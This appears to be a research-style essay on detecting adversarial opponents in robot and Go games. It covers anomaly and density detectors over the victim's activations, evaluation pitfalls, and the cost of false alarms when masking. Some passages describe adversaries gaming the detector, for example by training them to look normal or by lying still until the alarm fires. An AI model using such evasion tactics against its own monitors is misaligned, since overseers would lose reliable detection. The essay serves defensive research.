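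The *Kick and Defend* figures are harder to interpret because the goalkeeper generally wins whenever the ball misses the goal. Some of those wins may come from ordinary missed shots unrelated to how the goalkeeper looked. Testing a masked kicker against a motionless goalkeeper would help separate the two causes. If it missed as often as an unmasked kicker, seeing the goalkeeper would not be what caused the misses.

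Ordinary trained opponents can look unfamiliar too, as the wrestlers from other training runs did in *Sumo Humans*.

An opponent can therefore be harmful or harmless whether or not it is familiar. The table below sorts opponents by their effect on the victim rather than by how they were trained.

| | Harmless: the victim copes | Harmful: the victim makes serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar activations** | A normal blocker that the runner gets past. No alarm, correctly. | An opponent that triggers an ordinary response at the wrong moment. The detector misses it. |
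| **Unfamiliar activations** | The random blocker in *You Shall Not Pass*. False alarm. | The adversary in *You Shall Not Pass*. Correct alarm. |

The familiar but harmful case is hypothetical, since neither robot study looked for such an opponent. The random goalkeeper may belong with the harmful opponents. A test that classifies opponents by their training would count an alarm against it as false, but the alarm could still help the kicker.

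Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, draw the same distinction for image classifiers. They argue that a monitor should detect inputs the network gets wrong, and that detecting inputs unlike the training data is only a substitute for this. One of their classifiers labeled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 80.4% after the images were brightened by a factor of 2. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject all of them, even though the classifier labels about four correctly for every one it gets wrong. It would also accept the 6.3% of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

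In a test of six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, the monitor best at detecting unfamiliar images was not reliably the best at detecting errors. This approach is harder to apply to a game, where a mistake may develop over many timesteps and a loss may simply mean that the opponent played well.

### Can a density model fail even at detecting unfamiliar play?

The problem so far is that unfamiliar opponents can be harmless. Density models can also assign high probability to data that are plainly unfamiliar.

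Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained neural density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. One model assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. It needed an average of 2.39 bits per pixel value for the house numbers and 3.46 for the animals and vehicles, where fewer bits mean higher probability. The difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of density model made the same error, and averaging five separately trained models did not correct it.

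They attribute this to the house numbers having roughly the same mean as the training images but varying less, so that they "sit inside" the training data. The same thing could happen with a victim's activations. Suppose that 128 units are independent in normal play, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an opponent halves each unit's standard deviation. The average squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 128 to 32, so the average log-density rises by 48, and the detector would rate this opponent as more normal than any normal opponent.

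A general formula shows when this happens. If activations against an opponent have density *q* and the model has density *p*, the average anomaly score is

average of A(x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) measures how spread out the activations are, and the divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how badly the model fits them. In the example, the divergence adds 41 to the average score, but the lower entropy subtracts 89. This agrees with the observation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) that the failure is most common when the new data are simpler than the training data.

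Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a correction: a test that raises an alarm when a likelihood is too far above or below its usual value. In normal play, the squared Mahalanobis distance in the example has a standard deviation of 16, so a value of 32 is six standard deviations below average and easy to detect. The correction makes the detector better at detecting unfamiliar play, but it also gives harmless newcomers another way to set it off, so a blocker that stood still might now raise an alarm.

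### Limits that remain with a perfect model

Le Lan and Dinh show that density scores can mislead even when the model is exactly right, because density depends on how one writes down the data. If an invertible function *f* converts a value *x* into z = f(x), the density changes by a factor that depends on the slope of *f*:

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

A defender can run into this problem just by choosing where to record a unit's activation. Suppose the unit applies tanh to an input that follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The defender can record the value before or after tanh, and both recordings contain the same information.

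| Input to the unit | Density before tanh | Density after tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.76 |

An input of 2 has about one-seventh the density of an input of 0 before tanh, but almost twice the density after it, because tanh squeezes large inputs into a narrow range. The ranking therefore reverses without any change in the opponent or the victim.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of this kind can produce almost any ranking. They accept that people rarely design data to mislead a detector in this way, so their result shows only that the detector isn't guaranteed to work, and it may still work in a particular system. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the slope divides both densities and cancels.

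*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that any score computed from a single observation will detect some anomalies no better than chance. With 128 independent units, for example, an adversary could leave the lengths of the activation vectors distributed as in normal play but make every vector point in the same direction. Each density score would look ordinary, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A test on a whole episode could detect the missing variety, so the result applies most directly to detectors that score timesteps one at a time.

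A defender must therefore decide which anomalies matter. In Mittag and colleagues' tests on a simulated spacecraft landing, a density score was best at detecting a stuck control, and a different detector was best at detecting changes in the physics.

A better density model can be a worse detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a one-dimensional example in which normal data have mean 0, anomalies have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it gives large negative values high anomaly scores although the anomalies are mostly positive. A model with its mean moved far to the left fits the normal data poorly. But its anomaly score rises steadily from left to right, so its AUROC approaches 0.92. If the anomalies had mean −2 instead, the same model would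 do much worse than chance.

The same thing happened when Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to an image network's activations. As they replaced the fitted covariances with an identity matrix, the mixture described ordinary images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better. The number of components in the robot experiment was chosen by measuring how well the mixture fitted normal play, but this result suggests that the best-fitting mixture need not be the best detector.

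### How much do these limits matter for a victim's activations?

Researchers disagree about why the image models failed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame inaccurate models, arguing that a perfect model of animal photographs would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even a little random noise makes every image possible, so the true density is never exactly zero. Their reply applies to the games if normal opponents, like the runner, choose actions with some Gaussian randomness. A normal blocker could then lie down in the adversary's posture by chance, but this would be so unlikely that a very accurate density model should still give the posture a suspiciously low density.

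*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign high density to data it would almost never generate. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a tiny region can have a very high density and still contain hardly any probability. A Gaussian mixture can do this with one narrow component. A component with a weight of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.0001 has a peak ten times as high as one with nearly all the weight and a standard deviation of 1. An opponent that held the victim's activations near the narrow peak would get a high density score, even though such activations occur in only one in a thousand normal timesteps.

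Kamkari and colleagues therefore also estimate in how many directions the data can vary around each point, and accept an input only if both this number and the density are high. Their method matched or beat the best existing results for the same density models, but they tested it on images.

Density models may work better on data with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a neural density model on 47 tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC was 0.86, the highest of 14 detectors. They attribute the difference from images to the tables' fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. A vector of 128 activations is much closer in size to a row in most of these tables than to an image with 3,072 values, but units in the same network may be strongly correlated.

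Kim and colleagues count a failure only when most other detectors do clearly better, so density scores that "rarely" fail can still perform poorly. On one tabular dataset, the density model scored below 0.5, but so did most of its competitors. On embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from images or text, the AUROC ranged from 0.95 for one image collection to 0.50 for a set of film reviews.

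These results make it less likely that a density model of the victim's activations would classify unfamiliar play as normal. They do not show whether the model can distinguish harmless unfamiliar opponents from adversarial ones, because the tests count every anomaly as something to detect.

### Fitting the model to more kinds of opponent

The simplest fix is to record the victim's activations against many harmless opponents and fit the density to all of them. Whether this helps depends on where the victim's activations against new harmless opponents lie relative to its activations against adversaries.

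In a hypothetical example, two units each have variance 1. Their means are (0, 0) against normal opponents and (6, 0) against newcomers. The table shows the AUROC for telling adversaries from newcomers before and after the defender adds newcomers to the fitting data.

| Adversary's mean | Fitted to normal play only | Fitted to normal play and newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 0.50 | Over 0.99 |
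| (6, 1) | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The adversary at (0, 6) is as far from normal play as the newcomers are, but in a different direction, so the wider model can accept the newcomers and still flag the adversary. The adversary at (6, 1) resembles the newcomers, so a model that accepts them also accepts most of that adversary's activations. This makes it harder to detect than with the original model, which would have flagged it along with the newcomers.

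The robot studies give only weak evidence about which case is more realistic. The mixture fit two new goalkeepers in *Kick and Defend* well, which suggests that a few normal opponents may cover many similar ones. Random play looks more like the difficult case, because even a classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished it from adversarial play with only 68% accuracy.

Li and colleagues used a similar comparison to estimate how well a detector trained only on familiar images could perform. They trained a classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, and treated its remaining errors as the fewest such a detector could make. Training a classifier on the victim's activations against harmless newcomers and adversaries would test whether those activations contain enough information to tell the two groups apart. A poor result would not be conclusive, because a simple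 classifier can miss a real difference.

Nobody appears to have fitted a victim's density model to a deliberately varied population of opponents. Experiments with images suggest that training examples help mainly with cases that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly classed bottles and cans as "anything else" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A defender would similarly need examples that represent the unfamiliar opponents the victim will meet.

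A wider population may also include opponents that the victim handles badly, which would train the model to accept dangerous states. Guérin and colleagues improved image monitors by removing from the fitting data the images that the network had misclassified. A defender could similarly leave out episodes in which the victim fell without contact. Leaving out every loss would remove too much, since the runner loses 47% of episodes to the normal blocker, presumably often because the blocker blocked it successfully.

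### Adding a signal of harm

Another remedy is to combine the anomaly score with evidence that the victim is doing worse than expected. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value function V, which predicts the victim's future reward from the current state. Its error at each timestep is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t + 1)) − V(s(t))

Here r(t) is the reward and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If V is accurate for normal play, these errors average zero against normal opponents. A run of negative errors means the game is going worse than the victim predicted.

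An alarm that requires both a high anomaly score and a high prediction error could avoid flagging many newcomers. Suppose that, in the example with three kinds of opponent, the prediction error passes its threshold in 10% of episodes against either kind of harmless opponent and 80% against adversaries. If the two signals are independent within each kind of opponent, the combined alarm goes off in 0.5% of episodes against normal opponents, 77% against adversaries and 9% against newcomers, compared with 91% against newcomers for the anomaly score alone.

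A skilled newcomer could still trigger both signals by playing in an unusual style and winning fairly. The combined alarm may also come too late, because the prediction may not start to fall until the victim is already in trouble. KataGo often predicted a win with high confidence until one move before it lost its stones. A defender would have to check whether the alarm comes before the fallback needs to start.

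Neither robot study tested this combination. For image classifiers, Li and colleagues added a score based on unusual activations to one based on the network's uncertainty about its answer. The sum worked better for some networks on one set of images but gave no clear advantage on two others. Uncertainty about a label differs from an error in a predicted outcome, so these results are only a reason for caution about the combination.

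A defender who already knows which mistake an adversary exploits may be able to prevent that mistake without detecting the opponent. Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule to stop KataGo from passing too early. The adversary that had won more than 99% of games by exploiting this mistake lost all 1,600 test games against the modified KataGo. Such a rule responds to the agent's own move, so a harmless opponent cannot set it off just by being unfamiliar. However, it does not protect against other exploits.

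## How should such a detector be tested?

A test of an opponent detector should measure how often it catches unseen adversaries, how often it flags unfamiliar but harmless opponents, and how quickly it raises the alarm. Neither robot study measured all three. The most careful tests of detectors for reinforcement learning agents come from Mittag and colleagues, who published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 and a larger follow-up study the same year. They tested agents with faulty sensors, controls and physics rather than opponents, but several of their rules also apply to games.

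### Holding out whole opponents

The tester should divide the recordings by opponent, so that no opponent in the final test was used to fit the detector or choose its threshold or other settings. Dividing them by timestep puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Dividing them by episode solves that problem, but the detector can still succeed by recognising opponents from its training data.

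The final test also needs to include harmless opponents. Some should be normal opponents from new training runs, and others should be less ordinary, such as a half-trained blocker, one that moves at random and one that lies still. The tester should report a separate false alarm rate for each type, since a combined rate depends on the proportion of each type in the test.

Adversaries trained in the same way from different random starting points may resemble one another, so a stricter test also holds out a whole method of attack. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues similarly advise testing on families of faults not used in development, because they released their faults with their code and other researchers could tune detectors to them.

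Fitting a density model requires no adversaries, but its designer can still tune it to them by trying several layers or thresholds and keeping whichever catches the most. To avoid a related bias, Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each fault before running any detector, based only on how much the fault changed the agent's data. They also named their three main comparisons in advance. In a game, the tester could choose adversaries by how often they beat the victim, before looking at any anomaly scores.

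The test should include weak adversaries as well as strong ones. In OOD-RL-Bench, one detector's AUROC for detecting a change in the physics was 0.61 at the mildest setting and 0.93 at the most severe. A test that used only the most successful adversary against each victim could miss a similar difference in how well the detector catches weak and strong adversaries.

### Counting opponents and victims

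Thousands of episodes can give a precise detection rate for three adversaries and still reveal little about a fourth. Suppose a detector catches a share *q* of all the adversaries it might face, and the tester draws *k* of them at random. The chance that it catches all *k* is *q* to the power *k*. The lowest *q* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

q = 0.05^(1/k)

| New adversaries tested, all caught | Lowest plausible share caught overall |
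|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If none of three unfamiliar harmless opponents sets off the alarm, as many as 63% of such opponents might still set it off.

The number of victim agents matters too, because each has its own network and weaknesses. In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents in each of six simulated environments and fitted every detector afresh to each agent. They counted each agent, rather than each episode or timestep, as one observation, because all of an agent's episodes share its behaviour and the detectors fitted to it.

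These precautions changed one of the results. In a pilot study with a single agent, a detector that took the agent's actions into account had an AUROC 0.09 higher than one that ignored them. With ten agents per environment and a fairer comparison between timesteps, the advantage was only 0.01.

Testing three victims against three adversaries in a game gives nine pairings, but the results aren't independent because each adversary appears in three of them. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole victims and whole opponents. Adding adversaries would take fairly little compute. At the rate Gleave and colleagues report, 50 would take 1,600 core-hours, or about a day on a 64-core machine. New victims would take much more compute because they train for far longer.

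### Scores that drift when nothing is wrong

Anomaly scores can rise or fall during an episode even when nothing is wrong, and in a poorly designed test this drift can be mistaken for detection. In OOD-RL-Bench, a trained agent lands a simulated spacecraft in episodes of up to 500 steps, and each fault starts a third of the way through. If scores normally rise as the craft nears the ground, simply comparing scores before and after the fault starts will show an increase even if the fault has no effect.

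Mittag and colleagues measured this problem by labelling the last two-thirds of fault-free episodes as faulty. A detector that responds only to faults should then have an AUROC of about 0.5. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart scored 0.81. A density detector scored 0.38, which means its scores tended to fall during normal episodes. The before-and-after test would therefore make the density detector look worse than it is.

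They solve this by comparing each score with one from the same timestep of a matching fault-free episode, which starts from the same random seed, so any drift common to both episodes cancels out. Under this rule, the average AUROC of the detector that measures diverging trajectories fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than chance. The best detector, which predicts the agent's next state, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

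Good detectors can show this drift too. In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues applied the false labels, and eight of fifteen detectors appeared to find anomalies in fault-free episodes. The eight included the top-ranked detector overall, even though it already adjusts its scores for the usual drift.

An adversary is present from the first timestep, so a game has no adversary-free period to compare with. Score drift within episodes can still mislead a tester if episodes differ in length. Suppose scores don't depend on the opponent but rise by one standard deviation every 100 steps, and that normal episodes last 200 steps and adversarial ones 300. Pooling timesteps gives an AUROC of about 0.61, but comparing scores only at equal timesteps gives 0.5.

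Matching doesn't always work in games, because a score from step 250 has no counterpart in an episode that ended at step 200. One solution is to test the detector on a fixed opening stretch of every episode and report separately how many episodes ended sooner.

Matching also doesn't separate an anomaly from its consequences. Once a control jams, the faulty episode diverges from its fault-free counterpart, and Mittag and colleagues deliberately let the detector use the later differences. In a game, those differences would include the victim's fall, so a test of early warning should stop before the victim loses its balance.

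### False alarms at a fixed detection rate

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. A more practical measure is the false alarm rate at the threshold that gives a fixed detection rate, often 95%. For the jammed control in OOD-RL-Bench, the density detector had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.92. But at the threshold that caught 95% of faulty timesteps, it also flagged 51% of fault-free ones.

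Both rates should be measured per episode, because a small false alarm rate per timestep can add up to a large one over an episode. Finding the 95% threshold requires the adversaries' scores, which a defender facing unknown adversaries doesn't have. Testers should therefore also report both error rates at the threshold the defender would set from harmless play.

### Reporting the delay

A detector can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more evidence, so its false alarm rate means little unless the detection delay is also reported. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical method that makes this trade-off explicit, the sequential probability ratio test. At each timestep, the test updates the ratio of the data's probability if the opponent is an adversary to its probability if the opponent is normal. It stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower boundary,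 and the chosen error rates determine both boundaries.

Suppose that an adversary raises the average anomaly score by half a standard deviation, that timesteps are independent, and that the test may miss 5% of adversaries. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the test takes about 33 steps on average to reach a decision when the opponent is an adversary. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the average to about 51 steps.

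Average detection delays are hard to interpret because episodes without an alarm have no delay. On one fault in OOD-RL-Bench, the detector with the best overall AUROC had an average delay of 334 steps, the maximum, which means it never raised an alarm. Yet its scores separated that fault from normal behavior better than any other detector's did. In a game, a more useful measure would be the share of adversarial episodes in which the alarm came while the victim could still recover.

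### What the fault tests found

The follow-up study by Mittag and colleagues used four faults in all six environments: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in every reading, and a jammed control. The table shows the average results for the best detector and three others. The false alarm rates are per timestep. The delays use a different threshold, which about 5% of normal timesteps exceed.

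| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares predictions of the next and previous states | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 |
| Predicts the next state with several networks | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47 |

The kernel density detector estimates how common a state is by placing a small bump of probability on each recorded state, instead of fitting a few Gaussians. It and the Mahalanobis detector are the most similar in the study to the mixture model in the robot games. Both did much worse than the detectors that learned how states change. These two detectors judge each state separately, so they can miss a fault that produces an ordinary state at the wrong moment.

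With faults of medium strength, averaging the best detector's last 20 scores instead of using only the latest raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

These figures do not estimate how well a detector would catch an adversarial opponent. The tests had no opponents, and the detectors scored the agents' states and actions rather than the activations in their policy networks. An adversary wins through the victim's reactions, but three of the four faults altered a recording after the episode had finished, so the agent could not react to them. It could react only to the fourth fault, a jammed control.

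The results also varied widely between environments. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 0.645 for an agent swinging up a two-part pendulum and 0.959 for a simulated humanoid, so a detector's success in one game would be weak evidence that it works in another.

The reinforcement learning benchmarks that Aljaafari and colleagues review also lack adversarial opponents. Instead, they use noisy or failing sensors, corrupted actions, wind, altered gravity and changes to the agent's body.

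### What conformal calibration can guarantee

Conformal calibration, the method behind the episode-level thresholds described earlier, works by ranking. The defender takes the highest anomaly score from each of *n* held-out harmless episodes and sorts these from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share α of episodes, the defender uses the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

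as the threshold. With 99 episodes and a limit of 5%, this is the 95th score. If a new episode comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

This 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration episodes. A particular set may contain unusually high or low scores. With 99 independent episodes, about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 9%.

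A new opponent breaks the assumption that new episodes come from the same source as the calibration episodes. If its play makes the victim's activations unusual, its episodes will tend to rank near the top, and the calibration does not limit how often they pass the threshold. In the earlier example with three kinds of opponent, a threshold that flagged 5% of normal opponents flagged 91% of newcomers. Recording more episodes against the same normal opponents would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not change the 91%.

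The defender could extend the guarantee to new opponents by calibrating on one episode against each of many harmless opponents. If the next opponent comes at random from the same population, its episode is again equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A 5% limit then requires at least 19 opponents, even if the defender could record many episodes against each. The guarantee would still not cover kinds of players missing from that population.

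Calibration on normal play also cannot guarantee a detection rate. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim to guarantee a true positive rate, another name for the detection rate. Their method trains a model to reconstruct how the agent's state changes, and sets the threshold from the model's errors in the training environment. Those errors show how often normal play will exceed the threshold, but an anomaly that didn't change the distribution of errors would exceed it no more often than normal play. To guarantee a detection rate, they would need to calibrate on examples of the anomalies, and the guarantee would cover only anomalies from the same source.

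### The two robot studies against this checklist

The table applies these tests to the density model of Gleave and colleagues and the activation classifier of Caulfield Curley and colleagues.

| Check | Density model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries kept out of fitting | Yes | No, the same three appear in training and testing |
| Normal opponents kept out of fitting | Two each in *Kick and Defend* and *Sumo Humans*, none in *You Shall Not Pass* | None |
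| Other harmless opponents | Random play | Random play, but only after training on examples of it |
| False alarms at a fixed detection rate | Not reported | Not reported; 0.8% of normal episodes (a single episode) at the chosen thresholds in the 250-episode test, against familiar opponents |
| Delay | Not reported | About 36% of an adversarial episode |
| Scores compared at equal timesteps | No | No |
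| Victims and adversaries | One victim and one adversary per game | Three victims and three adversaries in one game |

The density experiment was closer to a test on new opponents, because its model was trained without adversaries. But it compared only average likelihoods over all timesteps, so drift could explain part of the difference if the episodes had different lengths. If a runner falls early, for example, a larger share of the timesteps come from the start of an episode.

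The classifier study has the opposite weakness, because it measured error rates during live play but only against familiar opponents. Its recordings are enough to run the test suggested earlier, which holds out each adversary in turn. Holding out one normal goalkeeper at the same time gives nine combinations and would provide the first false alarm rate for a normal goalkeeper absent from the classifier's training data. Even a perfect result would come from only three adversaries, too few to rule out a detection rate as low as 37% against others.

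The adversaries in both studies were trained only to win, so the measured detection rates may not hold for adversaries also trained to look normal.

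## What does a false alarm cost?

How much a false alarm hurts the agent depends on what the agent does when the detector fires. Masking the opponent's position protects the agent from an adversary but makes it play worse against a normal opponent. Whether a detector helps therefore depends on both its error rates and how common adversaries are.

### The price of masking

Gleave and colleagues measured both effects in *You Shall Not Pass*. The runner played 1,000 games against each opponent, with and without masking.

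| Opponent | Runner's win rate, unmasked | Runner's win rate, masked | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 53% | 22% | −31 points |
| Adversary | 14% | 99% | +85 points |

If the alarm comes at the start of play, a false one costs 31 percentage points and a correct one gains 85. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent is an adversary, given everything the defender knows. Masking changes the runner's chance of winning by

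0.85q − 0.31(1 − q)

This is positive when *q* exceeds 0.31/1.16, or about 27%. Masking can therefore be worthwhile even when an alarm is probably false, as long as there are fewer than about 2.7 false alarms for each correct one.

With 1,000 games per pairing, chance could move the 27% figure by about three points either way. Testing only one runner, one normal blocker and one adversary adds more uncertainty than that.

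Gleave and colleagues point out that extra information never hurts an ideal Bayesian agent on average, because the agent can give misleading information little weight. Such an agent would therefore gain nothing on average from masking. The runner has not learned to discount misleading information, so seeing the blocker's joints helps it against a normal opponent but badly hurts it against an adversarial one.

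### How common do adversaries have to be?

Let *p* be the share of adversaries among the victim's opponents, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Compared with never masking, the expected gain per game is

0.85 × p × D − 0.31 × (1 − p) × F

*D* and *F* are rates for whole games, not for single timesteps.

A detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms helps only if *p* exceeds about 1.9%. At *p* = 1%, using it loses about 0.7 points per game. In 1,000 games it would raise roughly 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct, which is below the 27% needed. If half of all harmless opponents trigger the alarm, perhaps because many are unfamiliar, *p* must exceed about 16% for the detector to help.

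The table shows the runner's overall win rate under four policies. Both detectors catch 95% of adversaries.

| Share of adversaries | Never mask | Always mask | Detector, 5% false alarms | Detector, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.6% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 29.7% | 55.8% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 60.5% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| 90% | 17.9% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

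When nearly every opponent is an adversary, permanent masking beats both detectors because each misses 5% of adversaries. The detector with 5% false alarms beats both fixed policies when *p* is about 2–87%. With 50% false alarms, that range narrows to about 16–78%.

The best threshold also depends on *p*. In terms of the likelihood ratio Λ(x), the runner should mask when

Λ(x) > 0.36 × (1 − p)/p

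The ratio must exceed about 36 if 1% of opponents are adversaries, but only about 3.3 if 10% are. A fixed target, such as 5% false alarms, does not account for this difference.

In the earlier example with normal opponents, newcomers and adversaries, the detector loses 0.7 points per game at a threshold of 1.645 if 1% of opponents are adversaries and the rest are normal. Raising the threshold to 2.78 reduces detection from 97% to 77% and false alarms from 5% to 0.3%, and the detector gains about 0.6 points per game. But it still flags 59% of newcomers at the higher threshold. If half of the harmless opponents are newcomers, and each false alarm loses 31 points, the detector loses about 8 points per game.

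### What the calculation assumes

The 31-point loss from masking was measured against the normal blocker, but unfamiliar opponents may cause most of the false alarms. Masking might hurt the runner little against a blocker that moves at random, since the runner can get past without seeing it. Against a skilled unfamiliar blocker, the loss could be 31 points or more. If false alarms lowered the score by only 5 points on average, a detector that flagged half of all harmless opponents would break even when 3% of opponents are adversaries, instead of 16%. A defender should therefore measure the effect of masking against the kinds of opponent that set off the alarm.

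The calculation also assumes that the adversary doesn't change its behaviour once the runner is masked. The masked runner loses 78% of games to a normal blocker, so an attacker could lie down until the alarm went off, then stand up and block. If this worked as well as normal blocking from the start, the attacker would win 78% of games instead of 86%. Masking would then gain the runner only 8 percentage points, and adversaries would have to make up about 17% of opponents for the detector with 5% false alarms to be worth using. Standing up takes time, so the attacker would probably do somewhat worse. Neither robot study tested such an attacker. A fallback that lasts until the end of the game, like the one Caulfield Curley and colleagues used, would be especially easy to exploit.

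Finally, the formula treats each game separately. A defender who meets the same opponent repeatedly could wait for a second alarm before masking. If 1% of opponents are adversaries, and the detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the probability that an opponent is an adversary is 16% after one alarm and 78% after alarms in two games, provided the errors are independent. They may not be independent, because a harmless opponent with an unusual style could set off the alarm in every game. Repeated alarms would then add little evidence.

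### Measured results in *Kick and Defend*

Caulfield Curley and colleagues tested masking inside running agents. Against three adversarial goalkeepers, their three kickers won an average of 55.3% of episodes without masking and 72.5% when the activation classifier could trigger masking. The lowest win rate among the nine pairings rose from 24.8% to 63.2%, and the highest from 65.2% to 84.8%.

The average gain of 17 points is much smaller than the 85 points in *You Shall Not Pass*. One reason is that the unmasked kickers already won more than half of their episodes, and most of them faced an adversary trained against a different kicker. The alarm also came about a third of the way through a typical adversarial episode. The researchers did not test kickers masked from the start, so it is unclear how much the delay reduced the gain.

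They also reported no win rates against normal goalkeepers with the detector running, so the study measured only the benefit of masking. But the classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal episodes, so masking could have lowered the win rate against those goalkeepers by at most 2.6 points, if every false alarm turned a win into a loss. In that worst case, the detector would raise the overall win rate if adversaries made up more than about 13% of opponents. If each false alarm instead lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, as in *You Shall Not Pass*, the break-even share would be about 4.5%. Both estimates apply only to the familiar goalkeepers in the test.

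Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue that a miss, where an adversary is mistaken for a normal goalkeeper, matters less than a false alarm because an unmasked victim will probably lose to an adversary anyway. But their unmasked kickers won 55.3% of episodes against an adversary, and a miss also loses the improvement that masking would have brought. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a miss loses 85 points and a false alarm loses 31, so false alarms do more total damage only if they are more than about 2.7 times as common as misses. This can easily happen when most opponents are harmless.

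### Late alarms

An alarm that comes after the runner has lost its balance may be correct and still useless. If a share *r* of the possible gain remains when the alarm comes, the expected gain per game becomes

0.85 × r × p × D − 0.31 × (1 − p) × F

With 95% detection, 5% false alarms and *r* = 0.5, the break-even share rises from 1.9% to 3.7%. A late false alarm may also do less harm than an early one, because the victim has already played part of the game with full information. A defender would need to measure both effects at different points in the game.

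In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. They saved the state of the simulator and the robot's controller every few steps, then restarted from each saved state several times. In some restarts the robot continued, and in others it first carried out a short recovery routine in which it paused, sometimes released the object, and pulled its arm back. Comparing the outcomes shows how long each response remains useful.

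One robot controller failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures had a saved state from which continuing had at least an estimated 50% chance of success. For the recovery routine, 33 did. In those failures, the last such state came at a median of step 44 of 220 for continuing and step 64 for the recovery routine. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, detected 88% of the failures, but its average alarm came at step 133.

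Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues add that such comparisons need a baseline. For this controller, an alarm at a random time would also come after the last recoverable state in about 73% of recoverable failures. An alarm may therefore be late because the task became hopeless early, not because the monitor was unusually slow.

The same method would work in *You Shall Not Pass*. A tester could save the game every ten steps and restart it from each save with the runner masked and unmasked. Games against the adversary would show when masking stops helping, and games against normal blockers would show how much a false alarm at each point would hurt the runner.

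### A middle option

The classifier in *Kick and Defend* can leave an opponent unclassified, which delays a mistaken decision. But the kicker then plays exactly as it would against a normal goalkeeper, so it has no protection in the meantime. A milder fallback could provide some protection while the detector gathers more evidence.

After an alarm, the agent could switch to the runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained against both opponents, which won about 90% of games against the original adversary and 43% against the normal blocker. Switching would raise the win rate by about 76 percentage points if the alarm was correct and lower it by about 10 if the alarm was false.

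The table gives the expected win rate of each option for three values of *q*, the probability that the opponent is an adversary.

| Probability of an adversary | Original runner | Retrained runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 45% | 26% |
| 40% | 37% | 62% | 53% |
| 90% | 18% | 85% | 91% |

The original runner is best when *q* is below about 12%, the retrained runner between 12% and 70%, and the masked runner above 70%. A detector could therefore use two thresholds, switching to the retrained runner on moderate evidence and to the masked runner only on strong evidence. With 95% detection and 5% false alarms, switching only to the retrained runner would beat never switching if more than about 0.7% of opponents were adversaries. For switching only to the masked runner, the figure is 1.9%.

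These figures are for a runner that can switch policies at the start of play and faces the original adversary. The later adversary trips the retrained runner and also beats the original runner, so switching policies would offer little protection against it.

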